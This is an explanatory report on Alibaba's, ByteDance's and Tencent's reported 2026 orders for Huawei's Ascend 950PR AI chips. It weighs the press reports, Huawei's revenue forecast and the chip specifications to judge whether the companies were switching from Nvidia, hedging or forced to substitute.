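# Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent orders for Huawei Ascend chips in 2026

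## Who are the buyers, what are they buying, and what would count as switching?

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are China's three largest internet companies and major buyers of AI accelerators, or AI chips, which do the calculations for AI models. At the end of 2024, the American company Nvidia still supplied the vast majority of the AI chips in Chinese cloud data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). In spring 2026, news organisations reported that the three companies were ordering large numbers of the Ascend 950PR, an AI chip from Huawei, the Shenzhen maker of telecoms equipment and phones. They had bought little of its predecessor, the Ascend 910C. A Reuters story that The Standard carried in March 2026 described Huawei's struggle to persuade big private technology firms to adopt the 910C, despite a government campaign for domestic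 semiconductors.

The orders could mean that the companies have decided to switch to Huawei, that they want a second supplier, or that they cannot get the chips they prefer. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing what the companies use the chips for, because Huawei's chips suit some kinds of work much better than others.

### What the three companies need chips for

Alibaba began in e-commerce and owns the shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall. It also rents out computing power through Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Alibaba Cloud had 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that cloud revenue in the following quarter rose 53% from a year earlier to RMB61.0 billion (about US$9.1 billion), with demand from AI laboratories that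 train and run models as well as from carmakers, banks and biotech firms. Alibaba can rewrite its own software for a new chip, but it can't easily make these customers rewrite theirs, so it has a reason to keep stocking the chips their programs already run on.

Alibaba also develops the Qwen family of models and uses them in a consumer app and an office assistant. The consumer app now helps people shop, and Alibaba says 250 million users have tried this at least once. The division that holds the models and apps lost RMB10.5 billion in the September quarter, three times its loss a year earlier. 饶 reports that Alibaba attributed part of the increase to the cost of answering the app's users.

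Tencent owns Weixin, known abroad as WeChat, which has more than 1.4 billion monthly accounts, and earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments. It uses AI chips in several of these businesses. An AI model chooses which advertisement each user sees, and Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026), for the second quarter, attributed part of a 22% rise in advertising revenue to improvements in that model. Tencent also trains the Hunyuan models, which it now calls Hy, and sells an office assistant named WorkBuddy. By November, WorkBuddy had more than ten million daily users and processed over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Tencent's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026). A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. Each user therefore accounted for around ten million tokens a day, far more than anyone could type or read, because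 an AI agent rereads documents and its own earlier steps as it works. A newer assistant inside Weixin had also reached 30 million daily users by November, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026).

Tencent made large advance payments for computing in the third quarter of 2026. According to 李 (2026), in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*, the company said its computing is for upgrading the Hy models, running WorkBuddy, adding AI to its other products, and serving outside cloud customers.

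ByteDance is harder to describe because it is private and does not publish quarterly results as the other two do. Most of what outsiders know about its chips comes from unnamed sources in the press. The company owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, which rely on software to choose each viewer's next video. It also develops the Doubao models and chatbot, and sells cloud computing. Parameter's *Tencent stock gaming and AI propel earnings past Wall Street expectations*, from late 2025, ranked Tencent's chatbot third in China, behind Doubao and DeepSeek's app. By June 2026, ByteDance was spending enough on AI for Liu (2026), in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?*, to ask which smaller Chinese chip designers that spending might sustain. That month Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, described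 a reported plan to buy at least 50,000 chips from one of them, all for running models rather than training them.

### Training and inference

Training creates a model from data. The chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, calculate how to adjust each of its parameters (the numbers that make up the model), and repeat this with new batches for weeks or months. A large model takes thousands of chips, which must exchange results at every step before any can continue, so one slow connection or failed chip can delay them all.

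Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. One user's question doesn't depend on another's, so a company can divide its traffic among many separate groups of chips. The effects of using weaker chips are predictable, since the company buys more of them, pays more for electricity, and perhaps keeps users waiting a little longer. Training on weaker chips takes longer or needs more chips. More chips mean more connections that can fail, and a model that arrives half a year late may already be out of date.

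Inference on a large model still takes many chips. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up 2,400 gigabytes at one byte each. Huawei's best chip of 2026 holds 144 gigabytes, so storing the model takes at least 17 of them, and serving users takes more memory. But 17 chips, or a few dozen, are much easier to keep working together than several thousand, and the company can serve more users by installing another group.

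Inference also has two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes all the tokens in the user's request at once, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch parameters from memory again for each token. Memory speed is then the limit, and a chip with fast arithmetic may spend much of its time waiting for data.

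### Three Huawei chips

Huawei designed its 2026 chips around this difference. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, announced two versions of the same piece of silicon with different memory attached. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and less memory speed, so one version gets cheaper memory. Decode and training need fast memory and fast links between chips, and the other version gets those. With the older flagship, this gives three chips to keep apart:

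- The Ascend 910C was Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* puts its raw speed at around that of Nvidia's H100, which would have been competitive in 2023.
- The Ascend 950PR, which Huawei scheduled for early 2026, is the version for prefill and for recommendation systems.
- The Ascend 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the end of 2026, is the version for decode and training.

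Press reports usually call the 950PR an inference chip, which is a fair short label, but Huawei's own description is narrower and includes recommendation. Xu named e-commerce, content and social media as the fields where recommendation software needs more computing, and these are the original businesses of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent respectively. The 950PR therefore suited much of the three companies' everyday work besides chatbots. It did not suit training large models, so a big order for it is weak evidence of where a company plans to do its training.

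### CUDA and CANN

Developers normally write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, as a series of operations like multiplying matrices or normalising a row of numbers. A lower layer of software turns each operation into a small program, called a kernel, that fits the chip's memory and arithmetic units. It also manages the traffic between chips. This layer is CUDA on Nvidia's chips and CANN on Huawei's.

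With simple models, a developer can more or less leave the model as it is and change only the layer beneath it. But large companies write many of their own kernels to get more speed from Nvidia's chips, and those kernels do not run on Huawei's. Engineers have to rewrite them, check that the new versions give the same answers to within a small rounding error, and then tune them, because correct kernels may still run slowly at first. They have to repeat some of this work for each new model that uses unfamiliar operations. Training takes more work because it also needs kernels for the calculation that adjusts the parameters, and a small numerical error can build up over weeks until it spoils the run.

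Habit also affects switching, because developers at Chinese technology firms have generally worked with Nvidia's software. Reuters's sources, in the story carried by The Standard, said developers would be able to move their models to the 950PR more easily than to earlier Huawei chips. Huawei also promised to publish most of the code for its CANN software and to open the compiler's interfaces by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that CANN has more than four million developers but describes it as far smaller than Nvidia's CUDA.

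A company does most of the work of switching to Huawei chips once. After its engineers have moved a model and learned the tools, the next batch takes less work to put to use. A company that first bought the chips under pressure may therefore keep buying them.

### Switching, hedging and forced substitution

The US government limits which Nvidia chips Chinese companies may buy, and the Chinese government presses them to buy Chinese chips. An order for Huawei chips on its own is therefore poor evidence that Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent prefers them to Nvidia's.

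Switching, hedging and forced substitution differ in what a company would do if it could buy any Nvidia chip it wanted. A company that has switched has moved work to Huawei permanently and would stay there. A company that is hedging deliberately keeps two or more suppliers so that losing one does not stop the business, and it would buy many Nvidia chips but keep placing substantial Huawei orders. A company forced to substitute buys from Huawei because it can't get the Nvidia chip it prefers, and it would let its Huawei orders lapse. Nobody could test this directly in 2026, so the evidence has to be indirect.

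| What to watch | Switching | Hedging | Forced substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal Nvidia chip appears | Buys few or none | Buys some and keeps its Huawei orders | Buys all it can get and cuts back on Huawei |
| Where it trains its main models | On Huawei chips | On Nvidia chips, with some real training on Huawei's | On Nvidia chips, abroad if necessary |
| Software | Moves training and inference to CANN | Maintains versions for both | Ports only what it must |
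| Budget | Huawei's share grows even when Nvidia chips are available | Planned shares for several suppliers | Huawei's share rises and falls with the restrictions |
| Contracts | Long ones with Huawei | Long ones with more than one supplier | Short ones, renewed as needed |

The three companies may not all switch to Huawei, and any one of them may switch for only some of its work. Tencent, for example, might permanently move its advertising models to Huawei chips but still want Nvidia chips to train Hy.

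The closest thing to a test of whether a company would switch is what it does when it can legally buy an Nvidia chip, but the result depends on which chip. If the only Nvidia product on sale is a weak one, refusing it doesn't show loyalty to Huawei, and a company may also refuse a good one because Beijing disapproves. Large orders, on the other hand, can overstate demand for Nvidia chips. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that more than three million units of one permitted card, the RTX PRO 5500, were on order in October. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of those orders. A buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a strong reason to order ten times what it needs. Such over-ordering can inflate orders for a scarce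 Huawei chip just as easily.

A company's choice of chips for training is probably the best indicator of its confidence in Huawei, since training is where a weak chip or immature software does the most damage. But this indicator lags, because Huawei planned its training version for the end of 2026, and a company still training on Nvidia chips in the summer may have been waiting for it. Porting is evidence of a buyer's commitment because it takes a lot of work, so it becomes weaker evidence as Huawei makes it easier.

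Budgets show a company's priorities for a whole year, but the reason for a change matters as much as its size. In early December, TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) relayed a report that the three companies were redirecting part of their planned 2027 Nvidia spending to Chinese chips after Washington tightened its rules. The timing fits forced substitution, but spreading the money across Huawei, smaller designers and the companies' own chips looks more like hedging.

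Long contracts are the most ambiguous of the five signs. A company that signs for several years and pays in advance is less free to return to Nvidia. But when chips are scarce, a supplier can demand such terms from everyone, and a buyer with no commitment to Huawei may accept them just to secure supply.

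## What orders were reported, and how large were they?

Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent published no contracts for Ascend chips in 2026. Public information about the orders comes from unnamed people who spoke to a few news organisations between December 2025 and December 2026. They described a yearly spending plan at ByteDance, an intention to order, orders already placed, enquiries about more orders, and the revenue Huawei expected from all its customers. Later coverage often did not distinguish between these, which made the three companies' orders look larger and better documented than they were.

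### The reports from December 2025 to May 2026

The largest sum reported for any of the three companies was also the first to be reported. On 29 December 2025, TechNode, citing the Chinese-language site Icsmart, reported that ByteDance planned to buy more than RMB40 billion ($5.6 billion) of Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. The report said ByteDance expected the first batch soon, under an initial order worth tens of billions of yuan. TechNode attributed this to "sources", without giving their number or positions.

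ByteDance's plan was for Ascend chips in general. It drew up the budget before it could test the 950PR, since Huawei did not send customers samples until January 2026. A batch that was close to delivery in December 2025 must therefore have been an earlier chip, most likely the 910C.

Reuters reported the first plans to order the 950PR itself on 27 March, in a story that The Standard carried. Two people familiar with the matter said that customers' tests had gone well and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to place orders. They and a third person said that technology firms intended to use the chip more widely than they had used the 910C. Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba did not reply to Reuters, and the story did not mention Tencent.

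Most of the numbers in later accounts also come from Reuters's sources. They said Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PRs in 2026, starting mass production in April and full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. A card (the processor with its memory and other components) would cost about RMB50,000 with ordinary memory. A premium version would cost about RMB70,000 and use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips vertically so that the processor can fetch data faster.

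Even on the first day, some coverage went further than the sources had. RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026) used the Reuters text, in which ByteDance and Alibaba only planned to order. The Hong Kong broadcaster added the headline and a photo caption stating that Huawei had reportedly already received orders.

Better evidence of actual purchases came a week later. On 3 April, Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*, published by The Information, that Chinese technology giants, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, had placed bulk orders for the 950PR totalling hundreds of thousands of units. Liu cited five people with direct knowledge of the purchase, more sources than any other account of the orders. They said the companies were preparing for V4, a forthcoming model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that the chip's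 price had risen 20% in recent weeks.

Because Liu wrote "including", the hundreds of thousands may cover other buyers as well as these three. ARY News relayed the claim in *DeepSeek's V4 model will run on Huawei chips, The Information reports*, which carried a Reuters summary, and TrendForce relayed it in *Decoding DeepSeek V4* (2026). Neither gave a figure for any single company. Reuters said Huawei and DeepSeek had not immediately answered questions it sent outside office hours.

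On 29 April, a few days after DeepSeek released V4, Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026) reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were "reaching out" to Huawei about new chip orders, citing three people familiar with the procurement discussions. Two of them said that cloud companies and firms that rent out AI chips were also scrambling to order, but did not name these companies. Huawei and the three internet companies did not respond to Reuters.

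A company that reaches out has not necessarily placed an order, and "new" could mean either additional chips or a first purchase. Reuters mentioned its March story about planned orders but did not report that anyone had placed them since. The companies most likely placed their first orders around the end of March, as Liu reported, and asked for more after V4 came out. But the Reuters wording would also fit a company that had not yet signed anything, so it can't confirm Liu's account on its own.

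Two days later, the Financial Times article *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026 based on orders it had already received, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Most of the year's orders were for the 950PR. Two people with knowledge of the matter said that China's tech groups had placed large orders for the chip. Huawei did not respond to the newspaper either. Arámburo (2026), in *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year*, summarised the story for Reuters, which could not immediately verify it.

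### How three names became attached to $12 billion

The Financial Times described the buyers only as Chinese tech groups. Neither the newspaper nor Arámburo named Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent. The newspaper mentioned DeepSeek as a user of the 950PR, which DeepSeek said it had worked with for V4, but reported no order from the company.

On 5 May, Tom's Hardware wrote that Huawei had based its $12 billion projection on orders from major technology firms including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue* also mentioned the three companies alongside the forecast. It said ByteDance had "committed" more than $5.6 billion, whereas Icsmart had reported that ByteDance was planning to spend that amount. The Deep Dive also wrote that the orders behind the forecast followed the release of V4. The Financial Times did not report that sequence, and Liu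 had reported bulk orders about three weeks before the release.

The $12 billion is what Huawei expected to earn from all buyers of all Ascend chips. A reader of the merged version could easily mistake it for the approximate size of the three companies' orders, but nobody with knowledge of those orders is reported to have said they were that large. Adding the names was still a reasonable guess, because Liu had named the same three companies a month earlier and it would be strange if none of them were among the Chinese technology companies placing large orders.

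The figure of 750,000 chips spread in a similar way. In March, Reuters's sources described it as a plan for shipments, but Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive presented it as a production target. All three reports appear to rely on the same two people, so the repetition doesn't make the figure more reliable. Adding up the sources in different stories could also count some people twice, because the five people who spoke to The Information could include some of those who spoke to Reuters or the Financial Times.

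### Do the figures fit together?

At roughly RMB6.9 to the dollar, the rate in spring 2026, Huawei's forecast comes to about RMB83 billion. The table below multiplies the reported volumes by the reported prices to show what could make up that sum. The 910C volume comes from TrendForce, which relayed a report by the trade publication EE Times China. The 910C price and the later 950PR and 950DT prices come from a Reuters story of 10 September. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relayed the DeepSeek figure from Bloomberg.

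| Chip and basis for the volume | Cards | Price per card | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR: Huawei's shipment plan, March prices | 750,000 | RMB50,000 to 70,000 | RMB37.5 to 52.5 billion |
| 950PR: the same plan, September price | 750,000 | RMB80,000 | RMB60 billion |
| 910C: Huawei's production plan, price at the start of 2026 | 600,000 | RMB90,000 | RMB54 billion |
| 950DT: DeepSeek's plan for one data centre, September price | 160,000 | RMB250,000 | RMB40 billion |

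Sales of the 950PR alone can't account for the forecast. At March prices, the entire shipment plan would bring in $5.4 billion to $7.6 billion, roughly RMB30 billion to RMB45 billion less than the forecast. The upper revenue figure fits the Financial Times's statement that most orders were for this chip. If "most" means most of the money, the average card would have to cost more than about RMB55,000, which would require at least a quarter of the buyers' cards to be the premium version.

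Sales of the 910C could fill the gap if Huawei sold between 340,000 and 500,000 of them at RMB90,000 each. It reportedly planned to make about 600,000 in 2026, double its 2025 output. If Huawei sold every chip in both plans at these prices, it would earn RMB91.5 billion to RMB106.5 billion, somewhat more than its forecast. It may have expected to deliver fewer chips than it planned, give large buyers a discount, or keep some chips for its own cloud business.

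Huawei's AI chip revenue may also include sales of complete servers. Huawei sells Ascend chips both on single cards and in large systems, including one that, according to Tom's Hardware, links 384 chips through optical connections. The price of such a system also covers cabinets, networking and other processors. If Huawei counts all of that as AI chip revenue, it earns more per chip than the card prices suggest. The 2025 figures offer some support for this. Half of 600,000 is 300,000 910Cs, worth about $3.8 billion at RMB90,000 each, but Huawei's AI chip revenue that year was reportedly $7.5 billion. The rest had to come from servers, older chips or higher prices.

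Price rises explain less of the gap. If the 20% increase that Liu reported applied to both versions of the 950PR, 750,000 cards would be worth between RMB45 billion and RMB63 billion, well short of RMB83 billion. Reuters reported that by September the 950PR cost more than RMB80,000, up from about RMB60,000 at the start of the year, and the 910C cost more than RMB110,000, up from about RMB90,000. Those increases may have raised Huawei's eventual revenue, but the company made its forecast by 1 May and probably did not count on all of them. Buyers who had agreed a price in the spring may not have paid the higher one, either.

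The 950DT probably contributes little to the 2026 total, because Huawei scheduled it for the fourth quarter. In September Huawei was quoting more than RMB250,000 a card, 20% to 50% above its quotes of two months earlier. At that price, DeepSeek's reported plan for at least 160,000 cards would cost at least RMB40 billion, which is the size of ByteDance's entire reported Ascend budget for 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were therefore not the only customers who could place very large orders with Huawei.

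The $12 billion forecast may also understate what customers had asked for. The people who spoke to the Financial Times said it could rise if Huawei increased production faster than it projected. This suggests that Huawei expected to find buyers for the extra chips, so the forecast probably reflects what Huawei thought it could supply in 2026. For comparison, Nvidia's sales in China came to $17.1 billion in its fiscal year 2025, mostly from the H20, a chip it had weakened to meet US export rules. Huawei's forecast is more than half of Morgan Stanley's estimate of about $21 billion for all Chinese suppliers' AI chip sales in 2026.

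### ByteDance's RMB40 billion

If ByteDance spent its whole RMB40 billion on the 950PR, it would get about 570,000 premium cards or 800,000 cheaper ones. It would take at least three-quarters, and perhaps all, of the 750,000 cards Huawei planned to ship to all its customers. Alibaba, Tencent, cloud companies and chip-rental firms were also trying to buy that year. So the RMB40 billion, the shipment plan and the reports of large orders from several companies can't all describe deliveries of the same chip in the same year.

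They can all be true if ByteDance planned to buy a mix of chips. If it spent half the money on 910Cs at RMB90,000 each and half on 950PRs at March prices, it would get about 220,000 of the older chip and between 290,000 and 400,000 of the newer one, leaving at least 350,000 950PRs for other buyers. But 220,000 cards would be over a third of Huawei's planned 910C output, and big private technology firms had been reluctant to buy that chip in quantity. Spending on complete servers would also reduce the conflict, because the same budget would then buy fewer chips.

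Over-ordering could also explain the figure. Wccftech's *ByteDance Reportedly Acquires 100,000 of Huawei’s Ascend 910B AI Chips* relayed a Reuters report that ByteDance had ordered more than 100,000 of an earlier Ascend chip and received only about 30% of them. At the same rate, an order worth RMB40 billion would produce RMB12 billion of deliveries, so a budget based on that order would overstate what ByteDance expected to spend.

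Or ByteDance may have changed its mind. It made the plan three months before Reuters reported that the 950PR had done well in tests, and a yearly budget is much less binding than a signed order. The amount is conceivable for a company of this size. Tencent had planned to spend at least RMB30 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one source cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story of 2 December.

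### How the orders divide among the three companies

By early December 2026, no one had reported how many 950PRs Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent had each ordered. Later reports ranked some of the companies' suppliers, which allows at least a partial check on the claims from the spring.

The reported orders are easiest to check for ByteDance. Three people told Reuters in September that Huawei was ByteDance's largest domestic chip supplier, followed by two smaller chip designers, Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX. One source also said that Iluvatar had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips for the year. If the ranking was by number of chips, Huawei must have been supplying more than 100,000. If it was by spending, Huawei could have supplied fewer, because the two companies' chips may differ greatly in price. Either way, ByteDance had become a substantial Huawei customer, although it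 could have done so by spending far less than RMB40 billion.

For Tencent, a single source told Reuters, in the December story that AsiaOne carried, that Huawei had been the company's largest domestic chip supplier in 2026 and would probably remain so in 2027. This is consistent with Liu's account of bulk orders in April, but it only ranks Huawei against other domestic suppliers and doesn't give the number of chips Tencent bought.

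Alibaba's purchases are the hardest to establish. Reuters reported in March that it planned to order, Liu reported in April that it had ordered, and Reuters then reported that it was seeking new orders. But the later stories do not describe Huawei's position among Alibaba's suppliers. In December, two people said that Alibaba planned to spend more on T-Head, its own chip unit, but were not reported to have mentioned Huawei. Alibaba may have bought as many 950PRs as the others, but the evidence that its early interest led to large purchases comes mainly from Liu's five sources.

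None of the three companies is reported to have denied these reports. They did not respond to Reuters in April or December, and ByteDance did not respond in September. Their silence is weak evidence of whether the reports are accurate, because a company that needs the goodwill of both Washington and Beijing has reasons to avoid discussing its chip purchases either way.

The evidence is therefore fairly firm that ByteDance and Tencent bought significant numbers of Huawei chips in 2026, and that large Chinese technology companies had ordered the 950PR in bulk by the spring. The reported card prices are also fairly firm, because the RMB60,000 that Reuters gave in September for the start of the year falls midway between the two prices it had reported in March. The 750,000 shipments and the $12 billion are plausible as Huawei's expectations, though each figure comes from two people. ByteDance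 plausibly planned to spend RMB40 billion, but it is doubtful that it ordered that much.

The technology giants' combined orders can only be estimated within a wide range. "Hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000 cards, which would have cost RMB10 billion to RMB14 billion at March prices. If Huawei had promised them every 950PR it planned to ship in 2026, their orders would have been worth RMB37.5 billion to RMB52.5 billion. The total could have been higher still if they were asking for more cards than they expected to receive. ByteDance might account for most of the total or for less than a third. It is also unknown whether any of the buyers had paid deposits or could still cancel.

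## Why did they turn to Huawei in 2026 after largely avoiding its earlier chips?

By mid-2025 Huawei was already selling the Ascend 910C, a chip that roughly matched Nvidia's H100 in raw speed, but Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had not ordered it in large quantities. In June 2025 The Information reported on the reasons, and Saleem summarised its findings in *China’s Tech Titans Aren’t Buying Huawei Chips Due To Overheating Issues*. The reasons concerned the chip and its software, Huawei as a supplier, American law, and the companies' existing stock of Nvidia chips.

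### The trouble with the 910C

ByteDance and Alibaba found in their own tests that the 910C sometimes overheated, according to AAStocks' *Technical Issues & US Sanctions Dampen Huawei Ascend AI Chip's Appeal* (2025), another summary of the same report. A chip that gets too hot has to slow down or stop, which is a nuisance in inference and a much bigger problem in training.

The testers also found Huawei's CANN software limited compared with Nvidia's CUDA. The companies had invested heavily in code for CUDA, and many expected Huawei to adapt to their platforms. The 910C also could not calculate directly in FP8, an 8-bit number format that saves memory. Huawei supplied a tool to translate FP8 models for the chip, but Saleem calls this workaround suboptimal.

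Huawei competes with these companies by renting out computing through Huawei Cloud, so a company like Alibaba would be relying on a rival for the main component of its own cloud business. Saleem reports that this made the big technology companies reluctant to commit fully. But Huawei Cloud was still competing with them when they ordered the 950PR in 2026, so the rivalry alone can't have been decisive.

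The legal risk came from the US Commerce Department, which warned in May 2025 that companies using Huawei's advanced AI chips without authorisation might be breaking export rules and could face criminal penalties. At least one Chinese data centre company cancelled a tentative order. Companies with large businesses abroad, such as TikTok's owner ByteDance, had the most to lose. Finally, the big companies still had some of the Nvidia chips they had stockpiled over the years, so they could wait.

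Huawei therefore sold the 910C mostly to state-owned enterprises and local governments. But ByteDance had ordered an older Ascend chip, the 910B, in 2024. Wccftech reported that ByteDance meant to use the 910Bs for undemanding inference and keep its best Nvidia chips for more important work.

### Smaller numbers and faster arithmetic

Much of the 950PR's advantage over the 910C depends on the number format a model uses. The format sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number, and fewer bits can represent fewer values. With 16 bits, the closest value to 2.4 is about 2.4004. In the most common version of FP8, an 8-bit format, the closest value is 2.5. FP4, the 4-bit format, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, so 2.4 becomes 2.

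In return, the chip runs faster. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so more fit on the silicon, and each fetch from memory brings in more numbers. On the Ascend 950, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the arithmetic speed. It also halves the memory a model needs. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. With 128 gigabytes of memory per card, storing them would take 25 cards at 16 bits per parameter, 13 at 8 bits and about seven at 4 bits.

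Models can tolerate a lot of rounding because each result depends on thousands of numbers, and many of the errors cancel out. Too much rounding still makes them less accurate, so the 950's 4-bit format, MXFP4, gives each small group of numbers a shared scaling factor, which fits the few available values to the range that group needs. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues found in *Unleashing Low-Bit Inference on Ascend NPUs* that accuracy collapsed at 4 bits with integer formats but not with HiF4, a Huawei format with several layers of scaling. The formats listed for the 950's main arithmetic cores include MXFP4 but not HiF4, so a buyer gets the chip's top speed only with models that stay accurate in MXFP4.

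### How the 950PR compares

In his September 2025 keynote, Xu gave round figures of 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion calculations a second) in FP8 and 2 petaflops in FP4 for the whole 950 series. The 950PR falls somewhat short of both. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* collects the detailed figures from Huawei's white paper, which lists one version with 32 working cores and another with 28. Huawei began selling the 28-core version on 20 March 2026 as the Atlas 350 card, whose speed is about a fifth below the keynote figures.

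The table compares both versions with the 910C, using Tom's Hardware's figures for the older chip, and with the H20 and H200, using Nvidia's published ratings. Speeds are in teraflops, or trillions of calculations a second. Nvidia's speeds exclude the increase it advertises for data with many zeros.

| | 910C | 950PR, 28 cores | 950PR, 32 cores | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 800 | 425 | 486 | 148 | 989 |
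| FP8 speed | No native FP8 | 804 | 919 | 296 | 1,979 |
| FP4 speed | No native FP4 | 1,561 | 1,784 | No native FP4 | No native FP4 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 112 | 128 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The 950PR is slower than the 910C by the older measures. Its 16-bit speed is 39% to 47% lower, and it reads memory at half the rate or less. One reason is that Huawei used less silicon. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the 910C's two processor dies at about 665 square millimetres each and the 950's at about 400. It suggests Huawei chose smaller dies because fewer of them come out defective.

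This seems to contradict BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026), in which sources told Reuters in March that the new chip offered a small improvement in raw computing power. Both could be true if the sources were comparing the chips on a model in FP8. The 910C has to convert FP8 numbers, and if it then calculates at 16 bits, it can reach at most 800 teraflops, compared with 804 or 919 for the 950PR.

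The 950PR was also cheaper than the 910C at the prices reported in spring. If the RMB50,000 card was the 28-core version and the RMB70,000 card the 32-core version, the 950PR cost RMB62 to RMB76 per teraflop at FP8, an 8-bit format. The 910C, at RMB90,000, cost about RMB113 per 16-bit teraflop. A company still running its models at 16 bits would have paid more per teraflop for the 950PR than for the 910C, so the new chip's price was attractive mainly to buyers ready to use lower-precision formats.

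Sources disagree about which type of memory the 950PR uses. Reuters's sources said the cheaper version has ordinary DDR memory and the more expensive one has faster HBM. Huawei lists the same memory for both versions and calls it a low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably not HBM in the usual sense, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor. Bandwidth matters more to buyers than what the memory is called, and the 950PR's 1.4 to 1.6 terabytes a second is low for a large AI chip in 2026.

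### The claimed lead over the H20

Huawei advertised the Atlas 350 as about 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. TrendForce attributes the claim to Zhang Dixuan, head of Huawei's Ascend computing business, and says it compares FP4 speed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* gives the ratio as 2.87.

Huawei's 2.87 figure is misleading as a comparison of FP4 speeds, because the H20 has no circuits for FP4 arithmetic. It can store a model in 4-bit numbers, but it must expand them to 8 or 16 bits before calculating. Dividing the Atlas 350's FP4 speed by the H20's FP8 speed gives 5.3. The ratio of their 16-bit speeds, 425 to 148, is 2.87, so Huawei's figure probably began as a 16-bit comparison and was later described as an FP4 one.

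The Atlas 350 does arithmetic 2.7 to 2.9 times as fast as the H20 when both use the same format, but the H20 reads memory 2.9 times as fast. If a chip has to read 100 gigabytes of parameters for each step of writing an answer, the reading takes about 71 milliseconds on the Atlas 350, 31 on the 910C, 25 on the H20 and 21 on the H200. The Atlas 350 should therefore be much faster than the H20 during prefill and slower by about the same factor during decode.

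A large company can work around the 950PR's slow memory by using the chip for prefill and chips with faster memory for decode. It can also use 950PRs for work that needs little decoding, such as recommending videos. A user's wait for the first word depends mostly on prefill, which may be why Reuters's sources praised the chip's response speed. A company with only 950PRs would notice the slow memory much more.

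The H200 outperforms the 950PR, with more than twice the FP8 speed and at least three times the memory bandwidth. It is even slightly faster in FP8 than the 950PR is in FP4. In April, Reuters also ranked the 950PR well ahead of the H20 but behind the H200. Price and electricity could narrow the gap, but a company that could buy both chips freely would have little technical reason to choose the 950PR for its hardest work.

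### What "more compatible with CUDA" can mean

Reuters's sources said technology firms were much happier with the 950PR partly because it was more compatible with CUDA. The sources and Huawei described models that were easier to move to the chip, which Huawei can achieve in several ways without making it run compiled CUDA programs unchanged. Neither said the chip could do that.

One way Huawei has tried to make switching easier is to build a chip that works more like Nvidia's. A CUDA programmer writes instructions for one thread, which handles a small piece of the data, and the chip runs thousands of threads together. Threads can follow different branches of the program and fetch data from scattered places. Earlier Ascend chips handled data in long blocks, so engineers often had to reorganise a calculation before translating it. Xu announced that the 950 would support both styles. It can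 also fetch memory in pieces of 128 bytes, down from 512, so it wastes less time when a program needs small items from many places. Engineers still have to translate the kernels, but they can keep more of the original structure.

Another way is to let engineers write kernels in a language that isn't tied to Nvidia or Huawei, such as Triton, which many developers already use on Nvidia chips. Compilers can turn the same Triton code into instructions for different chips. Huawei has released the code of its Ascend version, Triton-Ascend, and part of its own compiler (Open Source For You, *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*). Triton kernels may still need tuning for each chip, and engineers must first rewrite any kernels written directly in CUDA.

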